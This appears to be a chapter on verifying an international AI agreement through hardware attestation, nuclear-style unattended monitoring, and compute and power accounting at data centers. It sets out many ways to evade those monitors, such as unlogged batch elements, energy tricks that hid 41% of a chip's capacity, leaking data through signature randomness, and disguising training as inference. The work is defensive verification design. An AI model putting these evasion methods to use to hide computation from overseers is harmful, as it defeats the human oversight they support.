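### Binding the log's key to the recorder

The attestation report must also cover the key that signs the log entries. When the recorder starts, it creates a key pair and gives the security chip a hash of the public key. The chip signs this hash along with the register and the nonce. The approved operating system must allow only the recorder to request this signature, or another program on server 88 could submit its own key.

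The verifier can now trace an entry from 14:20 to the approved recorder on server 88, because the entry's signature identifies the key and the report links that key to the recorder. The chip can also block use of the private key whenever the register has a different value, so an altered recorder could not use it after a restart. This is evidence that the recorder created its own keys and that the prover has no copy, if the approved code cannot export them.

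The recorder may still sign a false entry, such as the altered transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

Research agents' programs are also difficult to attest, because the agents write new ones all day and nobody has reference values for them. Attestation works best for the parts of the site that rarely change, such as the operating system, recorder, scheduler, model-serving program and approved weights. The operating system can hash each new program before running it and log the hash, but the hash does not show whether the agreement permits the program.

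### An agent record bound to a signed report

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) combines the RATS architecture with records of individual agent actions. Each record contains the action, who or what authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. The security chip signs a hash of the outcome and a fresh nonce along with its register values.

An appraiser then judges both whether the action was authorised and whether the machine matched the operator's claims. Sokolov considers an authorised action on a machine with the wrong measurements the most interesting case, because the agent's record alone would have shown no problem.

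His experiment had four cases:

- A fresh report from a machine in the approved state passed.
- When he changed the measurement that represented the model, the appraiser found a mismatch.
- When he presented an old report in answer to a new nonce, the appraiser rejected it as stale.
- When he attached a forged outcome to a genuine report, the check failed because the signed hash belonged to the original outcome.

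Sokolov ran the experiment on a single workstation, using a program that imitates a security chip, and he does not claim any hardware guarantee. The agent record was synthetic, and the model's measurement was a placeholder instead of a hash of real weights. The checking program skipped the manufacturer's endorsements. The experiment shows that the steps fit together, but they still need to be tested with a real chip and a measured model.

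Signing every action separately would be slow, since security chips often take a noticeable fraction of a second per signature. A designer could instead put the root of the log's Merkle tree into the attestation report, so that one signature covers every entry up to that point.

### Confidential computing

Measured boot records which software started, but whoever controls the operating system may still read or change a program's memory afterwards. Confidential computing runs the program inside a trusted execution environment, where the processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks the rest of the machine from accessing it. The environment can also attest to the code inside it.

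Early trusted execution environments (TEEs), such as Intel's SGX, offered little memory and needed specially written software. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes their successors, confidential virtual machines, which can run ordinary applications. For AI work, the protection must also cover the accelerators. On a server with Nvidia's H100 chips, the virtual machine can check an accelerator's own attestation report before sending it data over an encrypted connection.

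Several chip designers, including Nvidia, Google and China's Huawei, have built or announced versions of the technology for AI, according to Baker and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that remote attestation can prove that nobody has tampered with the code on a chip and that the expected model has loaded. But current versions are typically unsuitable for large-scale work with the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A treaty on AI research would mainly concern those models.

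Cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection for customers against the owner of the machine. At a monitored data center, the prover may be both the customer and the owner. Keeping the prover's data secret from the prover would then achieve nothing, so the protected area would be useful mainly for programs that the prover must not alter or observe, such as the recorder or the verifier's tests.

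### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose signed certificates of what each job did, rather than only a list of programs. Their design depends on secure boot, which starts only approved system software, whereas measured boot starts any software and records its hash. The hardware vendor usually approves the software, but the parties might be able to transfer that authority to the verifier by revoking the vendor's keys.

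A job would go through these steps:

1. The prover declares whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the model weights, training data and user data. It does not have to describe the code separately, because the system software receives the code itself.
2. The system software compares the declaration with the code and the movement of data. During training, for example, accelerators repeatedly combine their updates to the weights. A job that the prover had declared as inference should not do this.
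3. The system software checks whether the model, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires, such as passing a safety test. It can also sign a log of the data and leave this check for later.
4. The chip signs a certificate stating, for example, that certain code and data produced a model, or that a declared model produced a piece of text.

The second step would require watching more than what leaves the cluster, since the prover could encode forbidden weights inside harmless-looking output. Identifying weights and data that the prover has disguised is still an open problem.

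The prover might also delete an inconvenient certificate. To prevent this, each chip could keep a count of its certificates that only goes up. If the count is 412 and the prover presents 411 certificates, one is missing. Alternatively, chips could slow down unless they receive regular confirmation that the verifier has their certificates, although this could let the verifier disable the prover's hardware.

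Another way to evade monitoring would be to connect unmonitored chips to a monitored cluster and run the undeclared work on them. Baker and colleagues suggest preventing this by having each chip require proof that its neighbours run the same system software. A limited version of workload certificates exists as open-source software, but nobody has shown that the complete system can withstand attacks by a determined government.

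### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation identifies the code a server is running but not the task an agent is doing, because the task comes from the agent's prompt. Otsuka and colleagues write that a related method, which gives attested credentials to running programs, "authenticates the container and not the content". If agent 2071 switched from working on a customer-service tool to designing a successor model, server 88 could still run the same approved software and report the same measurements.

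Machines that never report do not appear in the evidence, so the verifier needs an inventory from inspections, with a public key for each machine. The chip maker's endorsement is too general for this purpose because it covers every genuine chip of that type. If the appraiser accepted any such chip, a chip in another building could answer in place of one at the site.

The measured software may also have flaws. An approved program's hash doesn't change when someone discovers a serious bug in it, and neither do the reports it has already produced. Baker and colleagues note that Linux has millions of lines of code, and that people have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. They see more promise in small hypervisors with tens of thousands of lines, which experts could audit thoroughly. The parties can remove a flawed version from the approved list, but they may be unable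 to tell whether anyone has already used the flaw to falsify entries.

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can also defeat commercial protected environments. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. The prover owns the servers and so has this access, which means seals and joint inspections would have to make up for the weakness.

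### Whether rival states can trust the same chip

How much each country can trust attestation reports depends on who made the chip and who owns the data center. At an American site with American chips, China would rely on keys certified by a company under US jurisdiction. If the US government secretly obtained a certified key, it could sign reports for software that never ran. At a Chinese site with American chips, the United States would have more confidence in the reports, but China might fear that the chips could be used to spy on it or could be shut down remotely. Huawei chips would ease China's fear but would leave the United States dependent on a Chinese company's certificates.

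This suspicion already affects trade. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors.

One response is to improve commercial products until they are good enough. Aarne (2025), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that customers and regulators already have reasons to want this. He would extend attestation from individual chips to the whole data center and combine it with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. He sees international verification as a possible later use. That use would require more research and precise standards, because states cannot base an agreement on undefined features.

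Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test of part of this approach on two servers with eight H100 chips each. The added equipment is meant to support claims about where the computing takes place, how the prover uses it and which model is loaded. Attestation supports the claim about the model, while the claim about use depends on comparing a list of jobs with measurements from the machines. The team attacking the equipment does not show Lucid Computing its plan in advance.

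Baker and colleagues expect the security features in current chips to be hackable. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified security module from Intel. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

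To trust a rival's chip, the verifier would need to inspect its design for backdoors. The verifier would then take apart a random sample of chips and scan them layer by layer to confirm they match the design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, though inspectors might concentrate on the part that handles security. They would also have to examine the memory that holds the first startup code, since malicious code there could misreport its own hash.

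Cankaya thinks this effort would be better spent elsewhere. In his view, a state should not trust any processor made or assembled abroad, even after inspecting it. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Securing a supply chain well enough for even one country's security agencies takes years, and his design does not need a chip that both states trust.

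Cankaya's argument is a convincing reason not to make attestation the only proof of compliance. *AViD Workshop 2026* also concludes that reports from trusted hardware in a rival's data center are probably insufficient on their own. But Cankaya accepts hardware signing keys as one layer among several, and many chips can already produce attestation reports. A first agreement could collect those reports without waiting for a chip that both sides trust.

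### What attestation adds to taps and replay

Attestation can add evidence from inside the boundary that the network taps monitor. If a small training experiment's gradients never leave one server, attestation could show that the server was running the approved monitoring software, and a workload certificate could identify the job as training.

Remote attestation also helps with records that never cross a tapped link, such as the name of the person or agent that assigned a task. If an attested recorder signed that field when the task began, the prover could not easily make up a different task-giver six months later.

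Attestation can make replay easier too. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so repeating an output requires the settings and internal state of the random-number generator, as Sokolov points out. An attested serving program could record these when it handles the request. Failed or missing reports would also give the verifier an immediate reason to audit particular machines.

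However, confidential computing encrypts the traffic between accelerators, which can interfere with the taps. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving it off during regular operation and using it for occasional tests on a small fraction of the hardware. Otherwise, the prover would have to give the encryption keys to chips under its own supervision so that they could analyse the traffic.

If a machine's reports look valid but its work repeatedly fails replay, the verifier should investigate the reports as well as the work. Someone with a stolen attestation key could sign a valid report for any software, so a long series of valid reports is no reason to replay fewer jobs.

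## Installing unattended equipment: the practice of nuclear safeguards

Taps, recorders and security chips would have to work for years inside a building the prover owns, mostly with no inspector present. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has run equipment under these conditions for decades.

An undated IAEA fact sheet lists 1,353 nuclear facilities and other locations under safeguards, the agency's system of inspections and measurements. It also lists 1,414 surveillance cameras, 25,600 seals and 1,240 systems that measure nuclear material without taking samples. The agency monitored 159 facilities remotely. The figures probably date from the COVID-19 pandemic, because the sheet reports that staff spent 271 days in quarantine. An earlier edition listed more cameras, 1,563, but only 137 remotely monitored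 facilities.

Inspectors spent 14,066 days in the field, about ten per site, so instruments have to monitor the sites unattended for most of the year.

### What an unattended station contains

A typical installation combines several devices, most of which a data center could use with little change.

| Equipment | Use in a nuclear plant | Use in a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance camera | Photographs a storage pool or doorway at set intervals | Photographs a pod's racks and cable entrances |
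| Electronic seal | Sends light through a fiber looped around a lid or door, and records the time of any break | Closes a cable duct or a tap's cabinet |
| Radiation monitor | Counts neutrons and gamma rays as material passes | Replaced by a network tap or power meter |
| Sealed cabinet | Holds the electronics and shows whether anyone has opened it | Holds the tap and its signing key |
| Backup battery | Keeps the instruments running in a power cut | The same |
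| State-of-health message | Reports battery charge, free storage and faults | The same |
| Remote link | Sends readings to the IAEA without a visit | Sends hashes to the verifier |

A seal leaves evidence of entry but does not prevent it. The other devices help explain that evidence. If a seal's fiber breaks at 02:10, the camera may show who was at the door, and the last state-of-health message may show whether the battery was failing. State-of-health messages need signatures as well, or an attacker could switch off an instrument and send "all normal" from a laptop.

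The Rokkasho plant in Japan can recover up to eight tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. According to the IAEA, the plant has more than 20 monitoring systems, with hundreds of radiation detectors that send data in real time to an on-site inspection center. The agency, the operator and the Japanese authorities began planning this equipment in the late 1980s, while engineers were still designing the plant. An agreement on AI could likewise require new data centers to reserve space, power and cable routes for monitoring equipment.

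### Authentication and encryption

The inspector needs to know that a reading came unaltered from the right instrument, and the host needs to know that the instrument sends nothing else. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) mentions features in installed systems that protect the authenticity and confidentiality of information. The inspector's and the host's needs can conflict, because if an instrument encrypts its messages with a key that only the inspector holds, the host cannot tell whether it is sending a temperature reading or a stolen design.

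The instrument could instead send readable data with a code calculated from a secret key. The host needs that key to check that the code is genuine and contains nothing extra, but a host that has the key can also forge readings. A digital signature avoids this problem because the host can check it but cannot forge it.

Signatures can still hide messages. Many signature schemes use a new random number each time, so one reading has a vast number of valid signatures. A sabotaged instrument could generate a few hundred of them and send one whose last eight bits match part of a secret. At one reading a second, this would leak about 86 kilobytes a day. A treaty should therefore use a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. Encrypting the link out of the building is still useful for keeping outsiders from reading the data, as long as the host can inspect each message first.

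Even accurate state-of-health messages may reveal too much. An article in War on the Rocks warns that patterns of chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. The messages should therefore cover only the monitoring equipment, not the accelerators. The article also argues that the inspected side should be able to verify what the other side collected, kept and disclosed, but it describes the ability of frontier computing monitoring to achieve this against a nation-state as unproven.

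With joint-use equipment, the inspector and the plant operator share one instrument. This saves money and lets both see the same readings, but it also gives the operator a chance to alter them. A safer arrangement splits the signal at the sensor and sends one branch straight to the inspector's sealed cabinet. Cankaya's optical splitters apply the same idea to network traffic. In a data center, power meters would be good candidates for joint use, as long as the verifier can seal and calibrate them.

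In a vulnerability review, specialists who did not build a device try to defeat it before anyone installs it. They might try to open the cabinet without leaving a trace, substitute readings or fake state-of-health messages, as a cheating host might, or make the device leak information, as a spying inspector might. Each side needs its own reviewers, since a rival's experts might find a flaw and keep quiet about it. Any change to the hardware or software requires another review.

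### Continuity of knowledge in Iran

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken account of material between visits. If inspectors count 20 containers, seal the room and later find the seal and the camera recordings intact, they do not have to measure every container again.

Iran accepted extra monitoring under a 2015 nuclear agreement. The United States withdrew in 2018, and from 2019 Iran gradually stopped carrying out its commitments. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes a February 2021 compromise under which the agency's extra instruments kept running and its staff serviced them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. The IAEA hoped to use the recordings to recover continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to the agreement.

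The first serious gap came at Karaj, a workshop that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. An incident in June 2021 damaged some of the equipment, and the IAEA lost data. In September, Iran let inspectors service equipment and replace storage media at every necessary location except Karaj. According to Crisis Group, Iran's representative argued that the workshop was still under security and judicial investigation. The agency installed replacement cameras in December but could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime.

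The agency avoided a similar gap at Natanz in April 2022, when Iran wanted to use machines that were under seal. Inspectors finished installing cameras before they removed the seals (IAEA, 2022).

That June, Iran ordered the removal of 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter. "Forty-something" other cameras remained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the stored data if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks, but Iran did not restore the monitoring.

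Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined the attacks, which ended on June 24. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited most of the undamaged facilities at least once by February 2026. Another war began at the end of that month. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that by June the agency had regained access only to the Bushehr power plant.

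Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, most of the way to weapons grade. In November 2026, IAEA inspectors still could not say where it was or conclude that Iran had not diverted it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) explains that Iran had declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and the agency had planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began.

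Inspectors may be able to recover some of this knowledge. If Iran opens its sites, they can weigh and test whatever uranium they find there. The IAEA handbook describes a similar method for used reactor fuel in sealed casks. After a gap in surveillance, inspectors scan the cask and compare its radiation profile with an earlier one.

The IAEA concluded in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about the production and current inventory of centrifuges, centrifuge rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Inspectors can count the centrifuges they find, but they cannot determine from that count how many others Iran made and moved elsewhere.

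A data center log could have the same weakness. After an outage, a matching hash can show that a stored model has not changed, but not what the accelerators calculated while the recorders were off. Iran's recordings, which stayed with the host, also show why the taps' hashes should leave the country promptly.

### A checklist for a data center

No international body has installed such equipment in an AI data center, so the following steps adapt nuclear practice and the lessons from Iran to the example site. The site has 40 pods and needs one front-end tap for each.

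1. Agree who supplies each device. The verifier should supply the taps, seals and cameras whose records it relies on, and give the prover their full designs and software in advance. The prover can supply the power, cables and retransmission equipment, which the verifier also inspects.
2. Choose units for destructive testing at random. Suppose the verifier delivers 70 identical taps, and the prover picks 20 to take apart. The other 50 provide 40 for installation and ten spares, which both sides keep under seal so that the prover cannot alter them. If six of the 70 contained a hidden transmitter, the prover would have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one did, the chance would be 29 percent. The verifier should later choose a few working taps for joint examination on site, in case someone has altered them since installation.
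3. Make tampering visible. Both sides seal and photograph each cabinet, and a camera covers it. Opening the cabinet should erase the tap's signing key, so that an intruder cannot use it to sign false hashes.
4. Provide spare power and storage. A tap has to run for at least as long as its pod can run on backup power. For a 50-watt tap, three days would take a 3.6 kilowatt-hour battery. The tamper sensor needs a separate battery that lasts until the next visit, because a long power cut would be a good time to open the cabinet. If the remote link fails, the taps also have to store their hashes. With one hash for every 100 single-token messages, three months of the agents' output would need less than 4 terabytes across the whole site.
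5. Fix the rules for repair visits. The verifier could service the taps every three months and make emergency visits within two days. A domestic investigation should not exempt any room, as it did at Karaj. Technicians should start the new device before they remove the old one, as at Natanz. The prover will also worry about spying. After the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran complained that the reward might tempt inspectors to gather intelligence. Technicians should therefore work under escort, and the prover should examine everything they take out.
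6. Decide in advance what happens in an outage. If each tap fails once in five years on average, 40 taps will produce about eight failures a year. A second tap on every link would prevent most of these from causing a gap. If both taps fail, the site's budget of unlogged accelerator-hours applies. Refusing a repair should lead to agreed penalties by fixed dates. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By then, inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for 15 months.

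### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

Inspectors can check for missing uranium by counting and weighing what is there. But copying a model leaves the original in place with its hash unchanged, so an inventory of the files at a site cannot show that no copy has left it.

Nuclear material also changes slowly enough for inspectors to monitor it through periodic visits. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to AP, and a gap of three to four weeks without cameras seemed tolerable in 2022. By contrast, one pod of 250 accelerators at the example site could finish an experiment of 10²¹ operations in under three hours. A repair delay that would leave a negligible gap in a nuclear record could therefore hide dozens of AI experiments.

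The biggest difference is in judging purpose. The enrichment level of a state's uranium gives inspectors a strong clue about its possible use, since weapons-grade material is about 90 percent enriched and most power reactors need less than 5 percent. No instrument can measure a property of agent 2071's attention kernel that would give a similar clue about its use.

Biotechnology may be a closer comparison. The article in War on the Rocks draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with fermenters. A silo is large, fixed and relatively easy to recognise, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data center is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products and military programs.

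## Checking that nothing is missing from the log

An append-only log protects only the entries in it. Suppose server 88 at the example site trains an experimental model overnight and its recorder never writes an entry. Every inclusion and consistency proof still succeeds, the witnesses sign the next checkpoint, and the seals on the taps stay intact.

A log is complete if it has an entry for every action the agreement requires the prover to record. The verifier tests this through reconciliation, which means adding up the resources the logged work should have used and comparing the total with independent measurements of the machines the verifier knows about. The comparison can use computing time, power, network traffic or memory. When it uses computing time, it is called compute accounting.

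### The balance of computing time

The basic equation is

accelerator-hours available = hours explained by logged work + idle and repair time + unexplained remainder.

The verifier calculates the total available accelerator-hours from its inventory. At the example site, 10,000 accelerators provide 240,000 hours a day. According to the log, the agents produce 1.5 million tokens a second. An auditor replays a sample of their requests and finds that one accelerator produces 200 tokens a second, so the agents need 7,500 accelerators.

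| Item | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 10,000 | 240,000 |
| Explained by the agents' tokens | 7,500 | 180,000 |
| Explained by declared experiments | 2,000 | 48,000 |
| Still to be accounted for | 500 | 12,000 |

The last row covers 500 accelerators, or 5 percent of the site. If repair records account for 200 of them and the prover says that another 200 were idle, 100 remain unexplained. Inspectors can check a repair claim by looking for the faulty machine. They need a power reading to check that an accelerator was idle, because one doing hidden work draws more power.

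The number of accelerators left to account for depends heavily on the replay speed. At 210 tokens a second instead of 200, the agents would need 7,143 accelerators, which would leave 857. At 190, only 105 would be left.

A cheater would therefore want the verifier to accept a low speed. If well-tuned software could produce 250 tokens a second on each accelerator, the agents would need 6,000 accelerators, and a prover who claimed 200 tokens a second could hide the work of another 1,500 accelerators. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this accounting with sensors outside the chips. One assumes that the declared work ran efficiently, so an honest prover with slow software would show a large remainder and would have to improve the software or let the verifier examine it. Baker and colleagues also warn that, even with such sensors, there is no simple way to deduce how fast an AI chip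 is computing.

### Batches, quiet hours and failed jobs

Accelerators usually process many requests together in a batch. Each step reads the model's weights from memory once, however many requests are in the batch, so adding a few more often takes little extra time. Suppose each batch contains 60 logged requests and four unlogged ones. Across the example site, the unlogged requests could serve 2,000 hidden agents without occupying any additional accelerators, and the balance of computing time would hardly change.

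Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists unreported batch elements among the ways to hide computation and offers a way to detect them. The order in which an accelerator rounds numbers can depend on the batch size, so the rounding errors in an output are evidence of how it was computed. If the auditor repeats the calculation with the declared batch and gets different errors, the declaration may be false. Cankaya reproduced such outputs exactly in software for several Nvidia chips. The check requires the prover to log the batch size, a single whole number, for every forward pass, or to keep the complete batches.

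Utilisation also varies during the day. If the agents' output halves for eight hours each night, 3,750 accelerators become free during those hours. That provides 30,000 accelerator-hours per night, enough for about 43 experiments of 10²¹ operations. A monthly average could hide this spare capacity, so the verifier should compare hourly totals for each pod and check that power use falls when the logged work does.

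Failed jobs use time without producing a result. If crashes waste 5 percent of the time spent on declared experiments, they account for 100 accelerators, and a prover who logs only successful runs will have a gap of that size even if they hid nothing. But a prover could also pass off hidden work as failed jobs, since the auditor has no finished output to check. The log should therefore record every start and restart, and the prover should keep each failed job's last saved state so that an auditor can replay a sample of failures up to that point.

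Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the job requires. A prover could claim that hidden work was repeated calculation. Limits on the bandwidth between pods do not have this weakness, because their effectiveness does not depend on how efficiently a pod does its declared work.

### The balance of power

The verifier can also measure power, without relying on the prover's software. It estimates how much power the logged work should have drawn and compares this with the reading from a meter on the supply. If the meter may be wrong by 3 percent, a reading of 12 megawatts could be off by 360 kilowatts, the draw of 300 accelerators at 1.2 kilowatts each. Over 30 days, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, those accelerators could perform about 3 × 10²³ unlogged operations.

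That is enough for about 300 experiments of 10²¹ operations each, the scale at which developers could have made about half of the innovations in Barnett's study. It is far too little for the largest training runs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites a former US rule that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 300 accelerators would need about 27 years to perform that many operations.

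The hidden accelerators could instead run research agents. At the speed found by replay, each accelerator serves four agents.

| Meter error | Power | Accelerators | Operations in 30 days | Agents they could run instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60 kW | 50 | 5 × 10²² | 200 |
| 1% | 120 kW | 100 | 10²³ | 400 |
| 3% | 360 kW | 300 | 3 × 10²³ | 1,200 |
| 5% | 600 kW | 500 | 5 × 10²³ | 2,000 |

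Measuring over a longer period, such as a month, averages out random noise but does not correct a meter that always reads 3 percent low.

The figure of 1.2 kilowatts also includes cooling, networking and ordinary servers. If these are already running and each additional accelerator adds only 0.8 kilowatts, 360 kilowatts would cover 450 accelerators. Changes in cooling also cause errors. If cooling normally takes 2.4 of the site's 12 megawatts, a hot afternoon that raises it by 15 percent adds 360 kilowatts, as much as 300 busy accelerators. The verifier should meter the racks separately from the cooling plant. Some error would remain, because servers have their own fans, which the prover controls.

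### Why the energy per operation is uncertain

Even a perfect meter measures only energy, and the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson and colleagues measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips and found that the number format made the largest difference, with 32-bit numbers taking about 13.5 times as much energy per operation as 8-bit integers. The values being multiplied changed the energy per operation by a factor of up to 1.88, because some values make fewer transistors switch.

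A cheater can exploit this by running the declared work cheaply and spending the saved energy on hidden work. It can also keep the chip's idle power below the level that the verifier has to allow for. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the hidden work that this energy could pay for, as a share of the machine's capacity:

hidden share = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + idle allowance.

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation are r_high and r_low, and r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden operation. For declared work in 16-bit numbers, the measured costs were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the idle allowance came to 0.26. If the declared work uses 42 percent of capacity, the hidden share is

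0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16.

The hidden work also needs time to run. The declared work leaves 58 percent of the time free, and the chip can perform 8-bit operations at twice the 16-bit rate, so a power reading cannot rule out hidden 8-bit work of up to 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the machine's entire 16-bit capacity. This is the worst case, and any other level of declared work gives a lower limit.

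That worst case may be unattainable, since it assumes the cheater has every advantage at once and estimates the energy of hidden operations as if they ran on zeros, which would compute nothing useful. But Kimpson and colleagues built a real evasion that hid 41% of a machine's capacity. They ran the declared calculations on values that take less energy to process and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work, so that total energy use matched an honest run.

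If the verifier reruns the declared work and measures its energy use, the limit falls from 1.16 to 0.34. This works only if the verifier knows the prover's clock speed, because a chip's voltage and energy use change with it. No method of observing the clock is ready for use, and without one the limit stays at about 1. Assuming that hidden work uses at least as much energy as the parts of a language model that the researchers tested lowers the limit to 0.071. Assuming that the chip was warm throughout lowers it to 0.059.

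Scaling 0.059 directly to the example site would give the capacity of 590 accelerators. Kimpson and colleagues do not give a limit for a whole facility, and they read the chip's own energy counter rather than the external meter a verifier would use. Still, their results suggest that the figure of 300 accelerators in the 3 percent case is optimistic, because it assumes that how much energy the declared work uses is known.

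### Recognising training from its physical traces

Power readings may be more useful for identifying the type of work than for counting operations. During training, but not inference, the chip updates the model's weights. This step mostly moves data in and out of memory, so power use briefly dips.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. They then tried four ways to make training look like inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the software on each method after training it on the other three, and it detected three of the four methods at least 99 percent of the time.

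The software had the most trouble detecting runs that mixed ordinary inference with training that updated only a small set of added weights. It caught 48 to 88 percent of these runs, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98 percent, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this evasion in mind, so it may work less well against a new one.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a way to identify training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Using data from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the method was 98.2 percent accurate, but its accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent against the most difficult disguised workloads. Software trained only on consumer chips often scored below 50 percent on data center chips, so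 a verifier would need examples from the hardware it monitors. The verifier would also need assurance that the prover had not falsified the readings, which pass through the prover's software.

Rahman and Tajdari's software misclassified about 3 percent of the ordinary non-training samples as training. If the same rate applied to the 7,500 accelerators that serve agents at the example site, about 230 would be wrongly flagged at any moment. To reduce these false alarms, the verifier could respond only to repeated alarms on the same machine, but a fault in the method might also cause repeated false alarms.

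*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of a chip's supply current and fitted the detector only to permitted work, which was inference and idling. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. However, if the prover secretly trains a model during the initial recording, the detector learns to treat training as normal and may later miss it without any sign of a fault. The verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording and replay the work that ran during it.

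Another approach is to give the chip timed tasks and infer from the results whether it is already busy. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores such tests for cases where neither the chip nor its server can be trusted. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the tests still run on the prover's hardware.

These methods work well for an agreement that bans training at an inference site. They help less with research agents, because the example site has 2,000 accelerators that are allowed to train models, and a hidden agent using an approved model produces the same kind of inference as a declared one.

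### Explaining the traffic

Hidden agents have to receive instructions and return results, and network taps may capture this traffic. The 2,000 hidden agents in the batching example amount to 50 per pod. In the usual message format, the answers from those 50 would add about 5 megabits a second to the 75 that each pod already sends.

A careful prover could make the increase much smaller by removing the wrapper around each token. Fifty agents would then need only about 45 kilobits a second, less than 0.1 percent of the pod's traffic, so the verifier cannot rely on the total volume. Cankaya proposes that all, or almost all, of the traffic leaving a pod should be reproducible from the recorded activity. If the prover labelled the hidden answers as a file transfer in its manifest, an auditor who opened those hashes would look for the file.

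He does not know how practical this is. Much of the traffic comes from administrators' sessions, file loading and job management, which are harder to reproduce than a model's answer. The mix of traffic at AI data centers is one of his open research questions. A designer could start by measuring the mix at a cooperative site and setting a limit for each kind of traffic that the prover cannot reproduce.

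### Memory challenges

Undeclared work also needs somewhere to keep its data. In a memory challenge, the verifier picks an unpredictable location in a machine's memory, and the machine has to return the contents before a deadline. A correct answer is evidence that the declared data is there. If the declared data fills the whole memory, there is no room for undeclared data.

The deadline has to be short enough to stop the machine from fetching the answer elsewhere. Cankaya gives these approximate times:

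| Source of the answer | Time |
|---|---|
| The server's own main memory | 70–200 nanoseconds |
| Another server's memory, over a fast network | 1–2 microseconds |
| A very fast solid-state disk | 3–6 microseconds |

On a carefully tuned connection, response times vary by tens to a few hundred nanoseconds. Cankaya estimates that using another server adds a delay about ten times as large as that variation. As far as he knows, nobody has yet demonstrated the test between two servers. The probe would also have to be close to the machine, since every network switch between them adds delay and noise.

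Memory challenges do little to detect the covert use of approved models. If hidden agents run on the same model as the declared agents, the verifier will find exactly the weights it expects. The challenges are better at detecting an undeclared model or the extra data that training keeps in memory.

### Verified wiping

In a verified wipe, the prover overwrites everything in a machine's memory, and the verifier checks that none of the old data remains. Legitimate data can then return over a tapped link. To avoid being erased, hidden data would have to leave and return over that link too, which would create hashes that the prover has to explain.

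Amodo Design has tested a method that works in three steps:

1. The verifier sends a random starting number.
2. The machine uses it to calculate a long series of values, each of which depends on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them.
3. The verifier asks for values from random locations. The deadline leaves time to read a stored value but not to calculate it again.

Calculating the values on the machine avoids sending them over the network, which would take two to three hours for the 500 terabytes in one rack. The verifier needs to calculate only the values it plans to request.

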